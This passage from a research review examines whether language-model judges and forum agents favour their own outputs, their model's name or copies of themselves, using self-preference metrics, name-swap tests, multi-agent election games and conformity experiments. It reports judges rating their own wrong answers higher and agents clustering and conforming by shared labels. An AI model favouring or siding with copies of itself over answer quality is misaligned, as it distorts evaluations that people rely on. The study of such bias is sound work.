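Suppose a judge's own answer is better 80 per cent of the time, and the judge votes for it in 90 per cent of those cases (*LSP* = 0.9) and in 60 per cent of the cases where it is worse (*ILSP* = 0.6). The unearned credit is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the missed credit is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the bias is 0.04. If the *LSP* were 0.85, the missed credit would also be 0.12 and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still vote for its own answer most of the time when it was worse. This is why Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on *ILSP* rather than the total bias.

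*ILSP* still contains the judge's trouble with hard questions. To remove it, the researchers look for other models that also gave a worse answer than the same rival on the same question. They put such a stand-in's answer in place of the judge's own, and ask the judge to vote again. The judge's probability of voting for the stand-in's bad answer is the quality-matched baseline. They subtract it from the probability of voting for its own bad answer:

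Δ*s* = *s*(own answer against rival) − *s*(stand-in's answer against rival)

When several stand-ins are available, the method averages over them. A judge that does not favour its own answers should have an average Δ*s* of about zero, however badly it marks.

Suppose an MMLU question asks which organ produces insulin. Qwen2.5 72B answers the liver, a stand-in model answers the kidney, and a rival correctly answers the pancreas. Qwen then judges each wrong answer separately against the correct one. On the real questions it had got wrong, Qwen gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0 per cent, compared with a baseline of about 42.7 per cent for other models' wrong answers. Roughly two thirds of the apparent favouritism was therefore a general failure to spot the right answer. The remaining 19.3 points are statistically significant, but they come from only 50 incorrect examples.

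Qwen's preference for its own wrong answers was 99.6 per cent against the tiny Llama 3.2 1B and 30.9 per cent against GPT-4o. After subtracting the baseline, the remainders were 12.2 and 11.7 points, so Qwen favoured itself about equally against both rivals. Qwen tended to reject Llama's answers even when they were right, probably because the explanations were poor, and it did this almost as often when the alternative was a third model's wrong answer.

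Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier lines of work in this way, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Panickssery and colleagues, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, which is the amount that would have appeared even if the judge did not favour its own answers. The remaining bias was zero or negative in 44 per cent of the experiments, and the results of half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant.

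The 10.4 per cent is an average over models that behave very differently, so it would be a poor estimate for any one of them. Here are the MMLU results by model. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Judge | Probability given to its own wrong answer (%) | Points left after the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0 | 12.9 |
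| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9 | −5.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2 | 0.9 |

Within each family, larger models generally keep more of their preference for their own writing when quality is equal. Qwen's raw figures barely show this, because the 3B model starts at 53.9 per cent and loses nearly all of it once quality is taken into account. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the three smallest Qwen models end up slightly below zero, while the 32B model keeps 11.9 points. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B keeps 20.0 points, based on only 20 incorrect examples, but both 70B Llama models are exceptions to the pattern and fall slightly below zero.

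### What the remainder consists of

Copies of Qwen share beliefs as well as a writing style. In the insulin example, Qwen may vote for the liver answer because it believes the liver produces insulin, and it would vote the same way if another model had written that answer. On a forum, copies voting for this reason would agree because of their shared belief, without favouring each other's writing.

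To test their choice of stand-ins, Roytburg and colleagues kept only those that had made the same error as the judge, so that the wrong answer stayed the same and only the reasoning changed. Averaged over maths, MMLU and code, three of the largest models still favoured their own reasoning over another model's: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. The other eight judges did not favour their own reasoning, with scores of zero or below.

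This still doesn't settle whether recognition or familiarity is responsible. A stand-in's reasoning is in another model's words, so it is probably harder for the judge to predict, and the baseline doesn't correct for that. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the effect on MMLU may come from a preference for certain styles of persuasion that models acquire during chat training. They also found that a judge was about as uncertain when voting on its own bad answers as on a stand-in's, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two. That fits the view that most of the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the question rather than the identity of the author.

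Some of the stand-ins came from the same model family as the judge. If a judge favoured its whole family, these stand-ins would have raised the baseline and hidden part of the effect. Roytburg and colleagues removed them, and the results hardly changed. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work that found judges favouring models from their own family, even when scoring answers against a rubric.

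An agent that reasons before it votes may be less biased or more biased, depending on the model and the subject. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning lowered unearned self-preference on maths, for example from 71.0 to 56.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B. The results were mixed once the baseline was accounted for. Reasoning cut the remainder for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but raised it for Qwen2.5 14B on maths from −2.8 to 18.4.

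### The summaries again

The results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries changed most. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average of 49.2 per cent and other models' inferior summaries about 67 per cent, a difference of −17.8 points. The difference for GPT-3.5 was −22.2 points. On XSUM, the differences were −22.8 points for GPT-4 and −19.8 for GPT-3.5. Panickssery and colleagues had based their case on these models and datasets.

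These four results are not enough to conclude that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries. The stand-ins for GPT-4 were DeepSeek-V3 and two models with 405 billion weights, all much newer than GPT-4. A stand-in's summary counts as matched to GPT-4's if both are worse than the rival's, but it could still be much better than GPT-4's. This is less of a problem in maths, where both answers are wrong, than in summarisation, where two summaries can be worse than the rival's by very different amounts. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and report that judges and their stand-ins had similar overall success rates, with a correlation of 0.85. That supports the averages across datasets more than it supports these four results.

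Another difficulty is that language models decided which answers were inferior. GPT-5 labelled the news summaries, using a prompt that the researchers had tuned against a small set of human judgements. For open-ended instructions, translation and truthfulness, the labels came from a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of these models judged its own answers, but they may share biases with the models under test. If they all favour long answers, for example, they will label longer answers as better. The three voting models also disagreed fairly often, with pairwise agreement between 0.60 and 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a label is wrong, a judge may be counted as biased for preferring its own answer even though that answer was better. Roytburg and colleagues recommend human labels for future work.

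The baseline removed about 99 per cent of the apparent effect on maths but 79 per cent on open-ended instructions. Models may favour their own writing more where quality is a matter of opinion, or the difference may just come from noisier labels, since the open-ended tasks have the least reliable ones. This matters for the forum because its posts resemble open-ended tasks much more than maths problems, and there is no answer key for a rule about citing sources.

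### Models from 2026

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Two studies from 2026 test much newer judges, and the studies' findings seem to conflict.

Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without seeing who wrote them. The researchers compare the rank an answer gets from its own model with the average rank it gets from the other seven:

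*D* = (average rank from the other judges) − (rank from its own model)

If the other judges rank an answer at 4.5 on average and its own model ranks it at 3, *D* is 1.5. Since every judge ranks the same answer, a model doesn't get a higher *D* just by writing good answers. *D* averaged 1.22 places (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The result held whether or not the judges had a list of marking criteria.

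A little of the 1.22 comes from the ranking itself, because a judge that moves its own answer up has to move others down. If every judge raises its own answer by 1.07 places, the other seven each fall by about 0.15 of a place, and 1.07 plus 0.15 is 1.22. The lift itself is therefore about one place in a ranking of eight.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no such favouritism in a task that used none of the models' own wording. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. They then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. A simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

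Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the others'. GPT-5.5 gave its own an average of 5.78 and the others 4.92. But most judges rated the same few models' selections highly, so Chae and colleagues estimated the effect again, adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and how generous each judge was. They also left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale, effectively zero. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points. When they included all ten judges but allowed each to have its own bias, they found no significant average effect, though the judges varied considerably. An average near zero across ten models is only limited reassurance about a forum where one model casts nine tenths of the votes, because that model may be one of those that favour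 their own selections.

Wording could explain why the two studies differ. The medical answers were in each model's own words, and the story selections were not. If judges respond to familiar phrasing, as Wataoka and colleagues propose, we would expect a preference only in the medical study. But the medical answers also contain medical opinions. A model that considers a certain drug the best treatment will recommend it and mark down answers that recommend something else. Ansari and colleagues' measure counts this as self-preference, even though the model would also favour any other author who agreed with it. The same-error check that Roytburg and colleagues used could be adapted to test this, with each model ranking its own answer against another model's answer that recommends the same treatment. If the lift of one place disappeared, the judges would have been agreeing with the advice rather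 than favouring the writing.

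## Whether the favour follows the writing or a visible model name

Suppose an agent on the forum runs on Qwen, and its instructions name Qwen as its model. It reads four equally good posts: one by a person, one by another copy of Qwen, and two by Llama. One of the Llama posts has a label that wrongly gives its author's model as Qwen. The other three posts have no model label.

If the agent favours Qwen's style, only the copy's post gains. If it favours text by any AI, all three posts by models gain relative to the person's. If it favours the name in its own instructions, only the mislabelled Llama post gains. The operator of a forum would want to know which of these preferences the agents have, because names are far easier to hide than style.

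### A taste for text by any model

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between options described by people and options described by a language model. The models tended to choose the options with model-written descriptions. Each model might have favoured its own writing or AI text in general.

To tell whether a model favours its own writing or just more appealing writing, we need to know how often each model picks each author's text. Suppose model A prefers its own descriptions to human ones 80 per cent of the time, and prefers model B's to human ones 70 per cent of the time. If B also picks A's descriptions 80 per cent of the time and its own 70 per cent, A just writes more appealing descriptions. If B instead picks its own 80 per cent of the time and A's 70 per cent, each model is adding about 10 points for its own writing.

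*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) makes this comparison with the data from Laurito and colleagues and detects no extra preference for a model's own text. A preference too small to detect could still exist. Comparisons with human text are also an insensitive test, because a model that nearly always rejects the human option has little room to favour itself further.

The summary tests by Panickssery and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all showed their strongest self-preference when the other summary was written by a person. Some of that may have been a preference for AI text over human text, which would fit Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that Llama mostly recognized chat-model writing in general.

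On a forum where every member is an agent, a general preference for AI-written text would benefit nearly all posts alike. The same preference would be present on the twin forum, where agents can't favour their own model, so it adds nothing to the amplification. It might disadvantage a person who posted on either forum, or an agent whose persona makes it write unlike a chat model.

### Swapping the names on two summaries

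Panickssery and colleagues also tested the effect of names by repeating their preference test with a note after each summary that named its source. In one version the names were correct, and in the other they were swapped, so that a judge's own summary had the rival's name. The table shows the judge's average preference for its own summary, where 0.5 means no preference.

| Judge and dataset | No names | Correct names | Swapped names |
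|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.582 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.431 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.511 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, both GPT models preferred whichever summary had their own name on it, though GPT-3.5 only slightly. GPT-4's two scores with names average 0.525, so whatever made it prefer its own summaries in the unlabelled test had little effect once the names were visible.

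On CNN/DailyMail, the swap lowered GPT-4's preference by only 0.05. GPT-4 strongly preferred its own highlights to begin with, so perhaps a name matters most when the judge sees little difference between the texts, though this is a guess from two datasets.

Adding names raised Llama 2's preference for its own summaries a lot, and it made no difference whether the names were right or wrong. If Llama 2 had been favouring summaries labelled with its own name, swapping the names would have reversed its preference. Something else about the longer prompt must have changed its answers.

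Even GPT-4's reversal on XSUM may have nothing to do with self-preference. GPT-4 has a good reputation, and a judge trained on text about it might prefer any summary labelled "GPT-4". The prompt didn't identify the judge's own model. To separate a preference for one's own name from a preference for a respected name, researchers have to keep the names fixed and change which one the judge takes to be its own.

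### Telling a model which model it is

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. Most of the experiments used a word-association task. The model gets a list of good words, such as "love" and "peace", and bad words, such as "hate" and "war", and has to write either its own name or a rival model's after each. It scores 1 if it gives its own name to every good word and the rival's to every bad word, 0 if it does the opposite, and about 0.5 if it has no preference.

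On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 0.901 against Claude and 0.984 against Gemini. Lehr and colleagues then ran the same test through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets other software use the model directly. The scores dropped to 0.513 and 0.527, neither significantly different from chance.

This is likely because the website adds instructions that begin by telling the model it is ChatGPT. Without such instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily led to misidentify themselves. When asked which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

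Lehr and colleagues therefore added one line of instructions that gave the model either its true identity or the rival's. The scores below show how strongly each model preferred its true name.

| Model and names compared | True identity in the instructions | Rival's identity in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
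| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |

Reputation can't explain these changes, because both names and the model's weights stayed the same. The effect also appeared with Kingo, a model the researchers invented, which had no reputation. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to make the model prefer it either, since the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened its preference for the other name.

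The models may have been role-playing. Lehr and colleagues tried to rule this out by also instructing them to be neutral and unbiased, which barely changed the results. I don't think this rules it out, since a model role-playing a neutral ChatGPT could still give the answers it predicts ChatGPT would give. But this matters less for a forum, because an upvote counts the same whether or not the agent was role-playing.

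The preference carried over to more practical judgements, though the effects were much smaller. In one test, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When its instructions said it was ChatGPT, it rated the chatbot 4.77 if GPT powered the chatbot and 4.61 if Gemini did. When its instructions said it was Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 for GPT and 5.12 for Gemini. In other tests, models rated security software, or a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another. Across all the tests, models significantly favoured the option that matched the identity in their instructions in 20 of 24 comparisons.

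None of these tests used text that the models had written, so they show favour for a name and things connected with it. That kind of favour may not follow the underlying model. A GPT-4o agent and a Gemini agent that are both told "You are Claude" might favour the same posts, while two copies of GPT-4o that are given different names might favour different ones.

Roytburg and Ippolito built agents whose instructions never mention a model. Such an agent may not know which model name to favour, even if the forum prints one beside every post.

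### The wrong name on a security plan

In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested how model names affect ratings of work the models had done themselves. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok maps of the steps an intruder could take through a computer network, and had each model choose a set of defences within a budget. The same four models then rated the plans from 1, "very bad", to 6, "excellent". The plans listed only the chosen defences and their levels, so they had hardly any writing style to recognize.

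In the first round of ratings, the plans were anonymous. The researchers then put the wrong names on them, so that the ChatGPT judge saw Grok's plan under the name "ChatGPT", the Claude judge saw ChatGPT's plan under the name "Claude", and so on. They measured how much each judge's rating of a plan changed when the plan had the judge's own name on it.

The average change was +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.19 for Grok and −0.26 for Gemini. Over all 108 comparisons, it was 0.0.

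Although the judges showed no overall preference for their own names, they did respond to a label that implied quality. When Malacaria and Zhang called a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44.

This result seems to conflict with the reversals that Lehr and colleagues found, but the judges may not have been able to identify their own model names. The prompt described each judge as a cybersecurity expert and required its model name in the answer without supplying it. A judge that couldn't identify itself had less basis for favouring "Claude" or "Grok".

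The comparison with the anonymous round is also imperfect. That round included weak plans, while the renaming test covered only the four models' plans, and the prompt encouraged judges to rate plans relative to each other. Without the weak plans, a decent plan might have looked less impressive, which could have hidden a small benefit from the judge's own name. ChatGPT's +0.33, on the other hand, may overstate self-preference. If every judge rates a plan higher when it has ChatGPT's name on it, the rise is due to reputation. To check this, we would need to know how the other judges' ratings of the same plan changed.

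### Elections among copies

The experiments so far had one model judging at a time. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues put groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents together and varied what the agents knew about each other. The agents came from up to five model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Each family supplied only one model, so any two agents from the same family were copies.

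The agents played two games. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. Those two saw the message and the vote in the next round.

- In Leader Election, the group had to choose a leader. With 12 agents, a candidate needed at least nine votes.
- In Exclusion, the agents voted to remove each other. About two thirds had to name the same target for a removal to happen, and the group won if it shrank to a certain size before the last round. That size was the number of agents in the smallest family.

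In some runs, the agents saw no model names. In others, each agent saw a family name for itself and for each of its peers. These names were either correct or shuffled so that every agent had a false one. The researchers also repeated the labelled runs with colours such as teal and coral in place of family names. They ran each version 50 times.

Whenever agent *i* had sent agent *j* its vote, they checked whether *j* voted the same way in the next round. They then used a standard algorithm to find clusters of agents that often agreed in this way.

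#### Measuring whether the clusters match the labels

The researchers compared the clusters with the labels using adjusted mutual information, or AMI. Mutual information measures how much an agent's cluster tells you about its label:

*I* = Σ *P*(*c*, *l*) log [*P*(*c*, *l*) / (*P*(*c*) *P*(*l*))]

Here *P*(*c*, *l*) is the share of agents that are in cluster *c* and have label *l*, while *P*(*c*) and *P*(*l*) are the shares in that cluster and with that label. The sum runs over every combination. Random clusters will match the labels to some extent by luck, particularly in small groups, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance:

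*AMI* = (*I* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*E* is the amount expected by chance, and *M* is an upper limit, commonly the average entropy of the two groupings. AMI is 1 if the clusters and labels match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose nine agents have three labels, with three agents each, and form three clusters of three. If the clusters match the labels exactly, *I* is 1.10 nats, which is also the upper limit. Random clusters of that size would average 0.34 nats. If one agent from each of two clusters changes places with the other, *I* drops to 0.67 nats, and

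*AMI* = (0.67 − 0.34) / (1.10 − 0.34) ≈ 0.44

So an AMI of about 0.4 in a group of nine is a fairly strong match, with most agents still clustered by label.

#### What the agents followed

The table gives the average AMI for groups with equal numbers from each family.

| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Leader, 9 agents | Leader, 12 | Leader, 25 | Exclusion, 9 agents | Exclusion, 12 | Exclusion, 25 |
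|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real model | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| True | Real model | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Shuffled | Label | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Shuffled | Real model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Without labels, copies hardly clustered together. Across all unlabelled experiments, including those with unequal families, AMI was between 0.02 and 0.08. With true labels it reached 0.76, and with shuffled labels the agents clustered much more with others that had the same false name than with their own copies.

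When the labels were shuffled, the clusters met the researchers' criterion for matching the real models only in the two experiments with families of four, three and two agents. With those family sizes, giving every agent a false name forces at least one whole family to share the same false name, so agents in that family that clustered by label also clustered with their copies.

Agents also clustered by colour labels. In Exclusion with nine agents and equal families, shuffled colours produced an AMI of 0.95 with the colour and −0.05 with the real model. Since colours have no reputation attached, the agents didn't need to know anything about a model family to cluster by its label.

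The models were also poor at detecting false labels. When asked for their model family without a label, they answered correctly 35 per cent of the time. When given a false label, they repeated it 78 per cent of the time and named their real family 11 per cent of the time.

Some of the small unlabelled values are more than two standard errors above zero, so copies may have agreed slightly more with each other than with other models. In the 12-agent Leader Election, agreement within families was 1.16 times as high as agreement between families, but each family had its own settings for how randomly it chose words. When all families used the same settings, the ratio fell to 0.99. With true labels, it stayed high, at 1.68. At least in that game, the slight extra agreement among copies seems to have come from the settings.

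Labels also made it harder for the whole group to agree. Groups of 12 elected a leader in 99 per cent of unlabelled runs but only 86 per cent of runs with true labels. In Exclusion, their success rate fell from 82.5 to 50 per cent. Favour for a shared label can therefore reduce agreement in a mixed group, because it splits the votes. It might increase agreement on a forum where nine tenths of the agents share a label, but these experiments didn't test that, since the largest family never made up more than 44 per cent of the group.

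### Familiar messages and familiar votes

The lack of clustering without labels could mean that the agents' messages were too similar for style to matter. Del Giudice and colleagues checked this with a style score, which measures how predictable agent *j*'s messages are to the model that agent *i* runs on:

*style score* = Σ log *P*ᵢ(message from *j*) / (total characters in *j*'s messages)

The researchers calculated each model's average score for messages by its copies and subtracted its average score for messages by other models. The score is closely related to perplexity, which Wataoka and colleagues think drives self-preference. The gap was at most 0.07 nats per character, and it depended on which model actually wrote the messages, regardless of how they were labelled.

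A gap of 0.07 nats per character adds up to 14 nats over a 200-character message, or a factor of about a million in probability. So the messages could contain a substantial cue to which model wrote them. But these scores come from messages taken outside the context of the game, so they don't show whether the agents detected the cue while playing.

The adoption score measures how ready an agent is to copy a peer's vote. The researchers took agent *i*'s full context just before it answered, added the line "VOTE:" followed by peer *j*'s choice, and calculated the average log-probability per token that *i*'s model assigned to that line. They again compared peers in the agent's own group with peers outside it.

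The gap, averaged over the four families in groups of 12, was very small without labels and larger with them. When the labels were shuffled, the gap followed the label rather than the real model. For GPT-OSS in Leader Election with equal families, the gap was 0.10 nats per token without labels and 0.23 with true labels. With shuffled labels, GPT-OSS had a gap of 0.16 for peers that shared its label and 0.06 for its actual copies.

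GPT-OSS's gap of 0.10 without labels is about five times its standard error, so the average hides some variation between models. Gemma had unlabelled gaps of 0.15 and 0.23 in Exclusion. These gaps could mean that copies favour each other without seeing any names, or that they vote alike because they reason alike. The adoption score can't separate the two explanations. When the researchers replaced Gemma with Seed-OSS, GPT-OSS's unlabelled gap in Leader Election fell to about zero. A stable preference for its own copies shouldn't depend on which other models are in the group.

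### Why a leader is not a post

A forum agent that reads a post about citing sources can evaluate what the post says. In Leader Election, the candidates have names like "agent_3", and nothing in the task makes one better than another. The group succeeds only if most of its members choose the same candidate, so any visible difference between candidates helps them coordinate. Agents might therefore use such a difference to choose a candidate without favouring it, just as people who have to meet in a strange city without phones might all go to the main railway station.

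Labels are even more useful in Exclusion, where the group has to shrink to the size of its smallest family and removing agents family by family is an obvious plan. In one run, an agent labelled "Gemma" proposed a first target because removing it would cut the "Gpt" side from three to two. The games don't reward agents for favouring their own family, as Del Giudice and colleagues stress, but they do reward agreement, and a label gives agents something to agree on. The labels' greater usefulness in Exclusion might also be why clusters matched them more closely there than in Leader Election.

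Some of the agents' reasoning does sound like favour. The researchers also ran a version with difficult multiple-choice science questions, in which the elected leader's answer became the group's. In one example, a Qwen agent had the correct answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, on the grounds that Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round, both of the Qwen agents it had contacted sent it the wrong answer, and it switched to that answer. The group elected the agent with the wrong answer. This could be favour for a name, ordinary conformity or both, and the researchers picked the example to illustrate the harm labels can do. Across the runs with nine agents, showing true labels lowered the share of correct group answers from 81.8 to 75.0 per cent.

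An agent in these games also has only one vote per round, so supporting one candidate means not supporting another. A forum agent can usually upvote as many posts as it likes, and it doesn't need to persuade nine others before a deadline. It therefore has less reason to use a label to coordinate votes, although it may still rely on one when it can't tell whether a post is any good.

The summaries and security plans are closer to forum posts, because the judges were rating pieces of work. In those tests, the effect of a visible model name ranged from a complete reversal for GPT-4 on XSUM to no average change in the test by Malacaria and Zhang. I expect the effect on votes for posts to fall somewhere in that range and to depend a lot on whether the agents know their own model's name.

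### If the forum hides model names

Hiding which model wrote each forum post removes the cue that had the largest effect in these experiments. In the elections, removing it made the clusters nearly disappear, even though the messages still differed in style. Agents mentioned a model family or its developer in 32 to 62 per cent of messages with true labels, depending on the game and the group, and in none without labels.

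Hiding names wouldn't remove a preference for style. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges that saw no names still favoured their own answers, though they may have preferred either the wording or the advice. The elections are weak evidence against such a preference on a forum, because the agents were choosing a colleague to lead, and the wording of a message had little to do with who would lead well.

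The forum would also have to check for other tags that could have the same effect as model names. The colour experiments suggest that almost any shared tag can divide agents into groups if each agent knows its own tag. A team badge could divide them this way, as could a prefix that an operator puts on all its agents' usernames. If one operator runs several hundred copies under the same prefix, their votes for each other might look like copies recognizing each other's writing, even if they are only responding to the prefix.

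## Whether agents adopt what copies of themselves say

An agent that upvotes a rule may not follow it. To detect whether agents adopt what their peers say, an experiment has to record an agent's position before and after it hears from them.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues recorded both positions for 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion weights. The models answered nine sets of multiple-choice questions. These included school and college science, logic puzzles, and a text version of psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth.

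Each model first answered alone, and the researchers dropped the questions it got wrong. They then asked the remaining questions again, along with the answers of seven earlier participants, who had all chosen the same wrong letter. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to that letter.

One version of the test grouped participants by model family. The instructions told a Qwen model that it was a Qwen model and that the other participants were a mix of Qwen and GPT models. The researchers then labelled each of the seven answers Qwen or GPT. Other versions replaced the model families with groups called Blue and Green, or with AI assistants and humans. For comparison, the researchers ran the test without mentioning any groups. The table gives the conformity rates in per cent. In the last three columns, the models had to explain their reasoning before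 answering.

| Groups | No labels | Peers from own group | Peers from other group | No labels, reasoning | Own group, reasoning | Other group, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | 13.3 | 16.4 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Blue and Green | 13.3 | 16.4 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| AI and human | 13.3 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Without reasoning, a typical model would give up 133 of every 1,000 correct answers to unlabelled peers, 164 to peers from its own family and 69 to GPT peers. Compared with unlabelled peers, the favour for its own family is 31 answers and the penalty for outsiders is 64, about twice as large. On the forum, such a penalty would make copies slower to adopt a rule from one of the hundred outside agents, but it wouldn't win extra followers for a rule that a copy had posted.

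The extra 31 answers are also the less certain of the two results. The rise from 13.3 to 16.4 per cent isn't statistically significant (p = 0.086), although ten of the twelve models conformed more to their own family. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest Llama model. It conformed on 40.8 per cent of questions when there were no labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent, and every kind of label made it conform less. Without that model, the average rise is 4.4 points and significant (p = 0.0017). This second figure deserves less weight because the exclusion wasn't planned, and researchers can usually find some model to leave out once they have seen the results. The gap of 9.5 points between own-family and GPT peers is significant with all twelve models included.

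Reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7 per cent, and removed most of the effect of the labels. Neither of the rates with labels, 8.1 and 4.7 per cent, differs significantly from that baseline, and Soffer and colleagues conclude that which group the majority belongs to largely stops mattering. But the two labelled rates still differ from each other by 3.3 points (p = 0.0017), about a third of the original gap. Many agents reason before they act, so the results with reasoning are probably the better guide to a real forum, though operators may turn reasoning off to save money.

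Soffer and colleagues wrote the seven peers' answers in advance rather than running models to produce them, and each answer was a single letter without any explanation. A letter has no style for a model to recognize, so the study tests the effect of labels. It can't show whether an agent gives way more readily to a copy because the copy's writing is familiar. The labels also named a family rather than an exact model, so a "Qwen" peer could be a different model from the same family instead of a copy.

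Another difference from the forum is that the models already knew the right answers. They conformed more on the kinds of question they found harder, so they might be easier to sway on a rule about sources, which has no right answer.

### One peer who disagrees

In Asch's experiment, people gave in to the group on about 32 per cent of trials, but only on about 5.5 per cent when one other person gave the correct answer. Soffer and colleagues repeated this with their models by having one of the seven peers answer correctly.

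When the six wrong peers and the correct one all came from the model's own family, the conformity rate was 15.5 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent without a dissenter. When the correct peer was a GPT model instead, the rate rose to 21.6 per cent. The models were more likely to adopt their own family's wrong answer when an outsider had given the right one. Blue and Green labels produced the same pattern, with a rate of 22.5 per cent.

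One possible explanation is that agents learn little from a label that everyone in the list shares, while a single GPT label makes the other six visible as a group. If so, visible model names might cause more favouritism on a forum with nine hundred copies and a hundred outsiders than on one where every agent is a copy. The rise disappeared when the models reasoned first, so this prediction may not apply to agents that reason first.

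### Groups that have nothing to do with the model

A shared family label raised conformity by 3.1 points, and so did a shared colour. The colours led to a larger penalty for outsiders than the family labels did. These results give no sign that a model is especially ready to follow its own family. Which peers count as insiders seems to depend on the groups named in the instructions. A GPT peer is an outsider to Qwen when the instructions mention families, but it would belong to Qwen's own group if they mentioned AI assistants and humans.

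Characters can form groups too. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents one-sentence personas and tested whether they followed peers with similar ones. The agents ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3 8B. Suppose an agent plays a retired nurse who grows roses. It answers a question correctly, then hears from a retired midwife with a vegetable garden and from a young racing driver. Each recommends a different wrong answer. The researchers define a "tribe coefficient":

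*TC* = *P*(agent adopts the similar peer's wrong answer) − *P*(agent adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer)

If the nurse switches to the midwife's answer in 30 per cent of trials and to the driver's in 10 per cent, *TC* is 0.2. In the experiments, *TC* was positive for all three models, and it increased as the two peers' personas became less similar.

Similar peers might have argued better, so Lei and colleagues also presented the same wrong argument under a similar persona and a dissimilar one. Agents still accepted it more often from the similar persona. When they removed the persona descriptions and kept the opinions, *TC* fell close to zero. Telling GPT-4o to judge arguments only on their logic also reduced *TC* considerably.

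The preference was stronger on harder subjects. Across 57 subjects, the correlation between GPT-4o's accuracy when answering alone and its *TC* was −0.70. The preference also appeared on questions without a definite answer, where the agent judged how well evidence supported a claim and its peers offered further evidence for or against it. These questions resemble a forum's debates about rules more than the science questions do.

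Personas could therefore weaken any tendency for copies to follow each other. A Qwen agent playing a nurse might follow a Llama agent playing a midwife more readily than another Qwen agent playing a racing driver. But Lei and colleagues compared peers by persona and not by underlying model, so their results don't show whether similar personas or a shared model would have more influence.

### What agents have seen their group do

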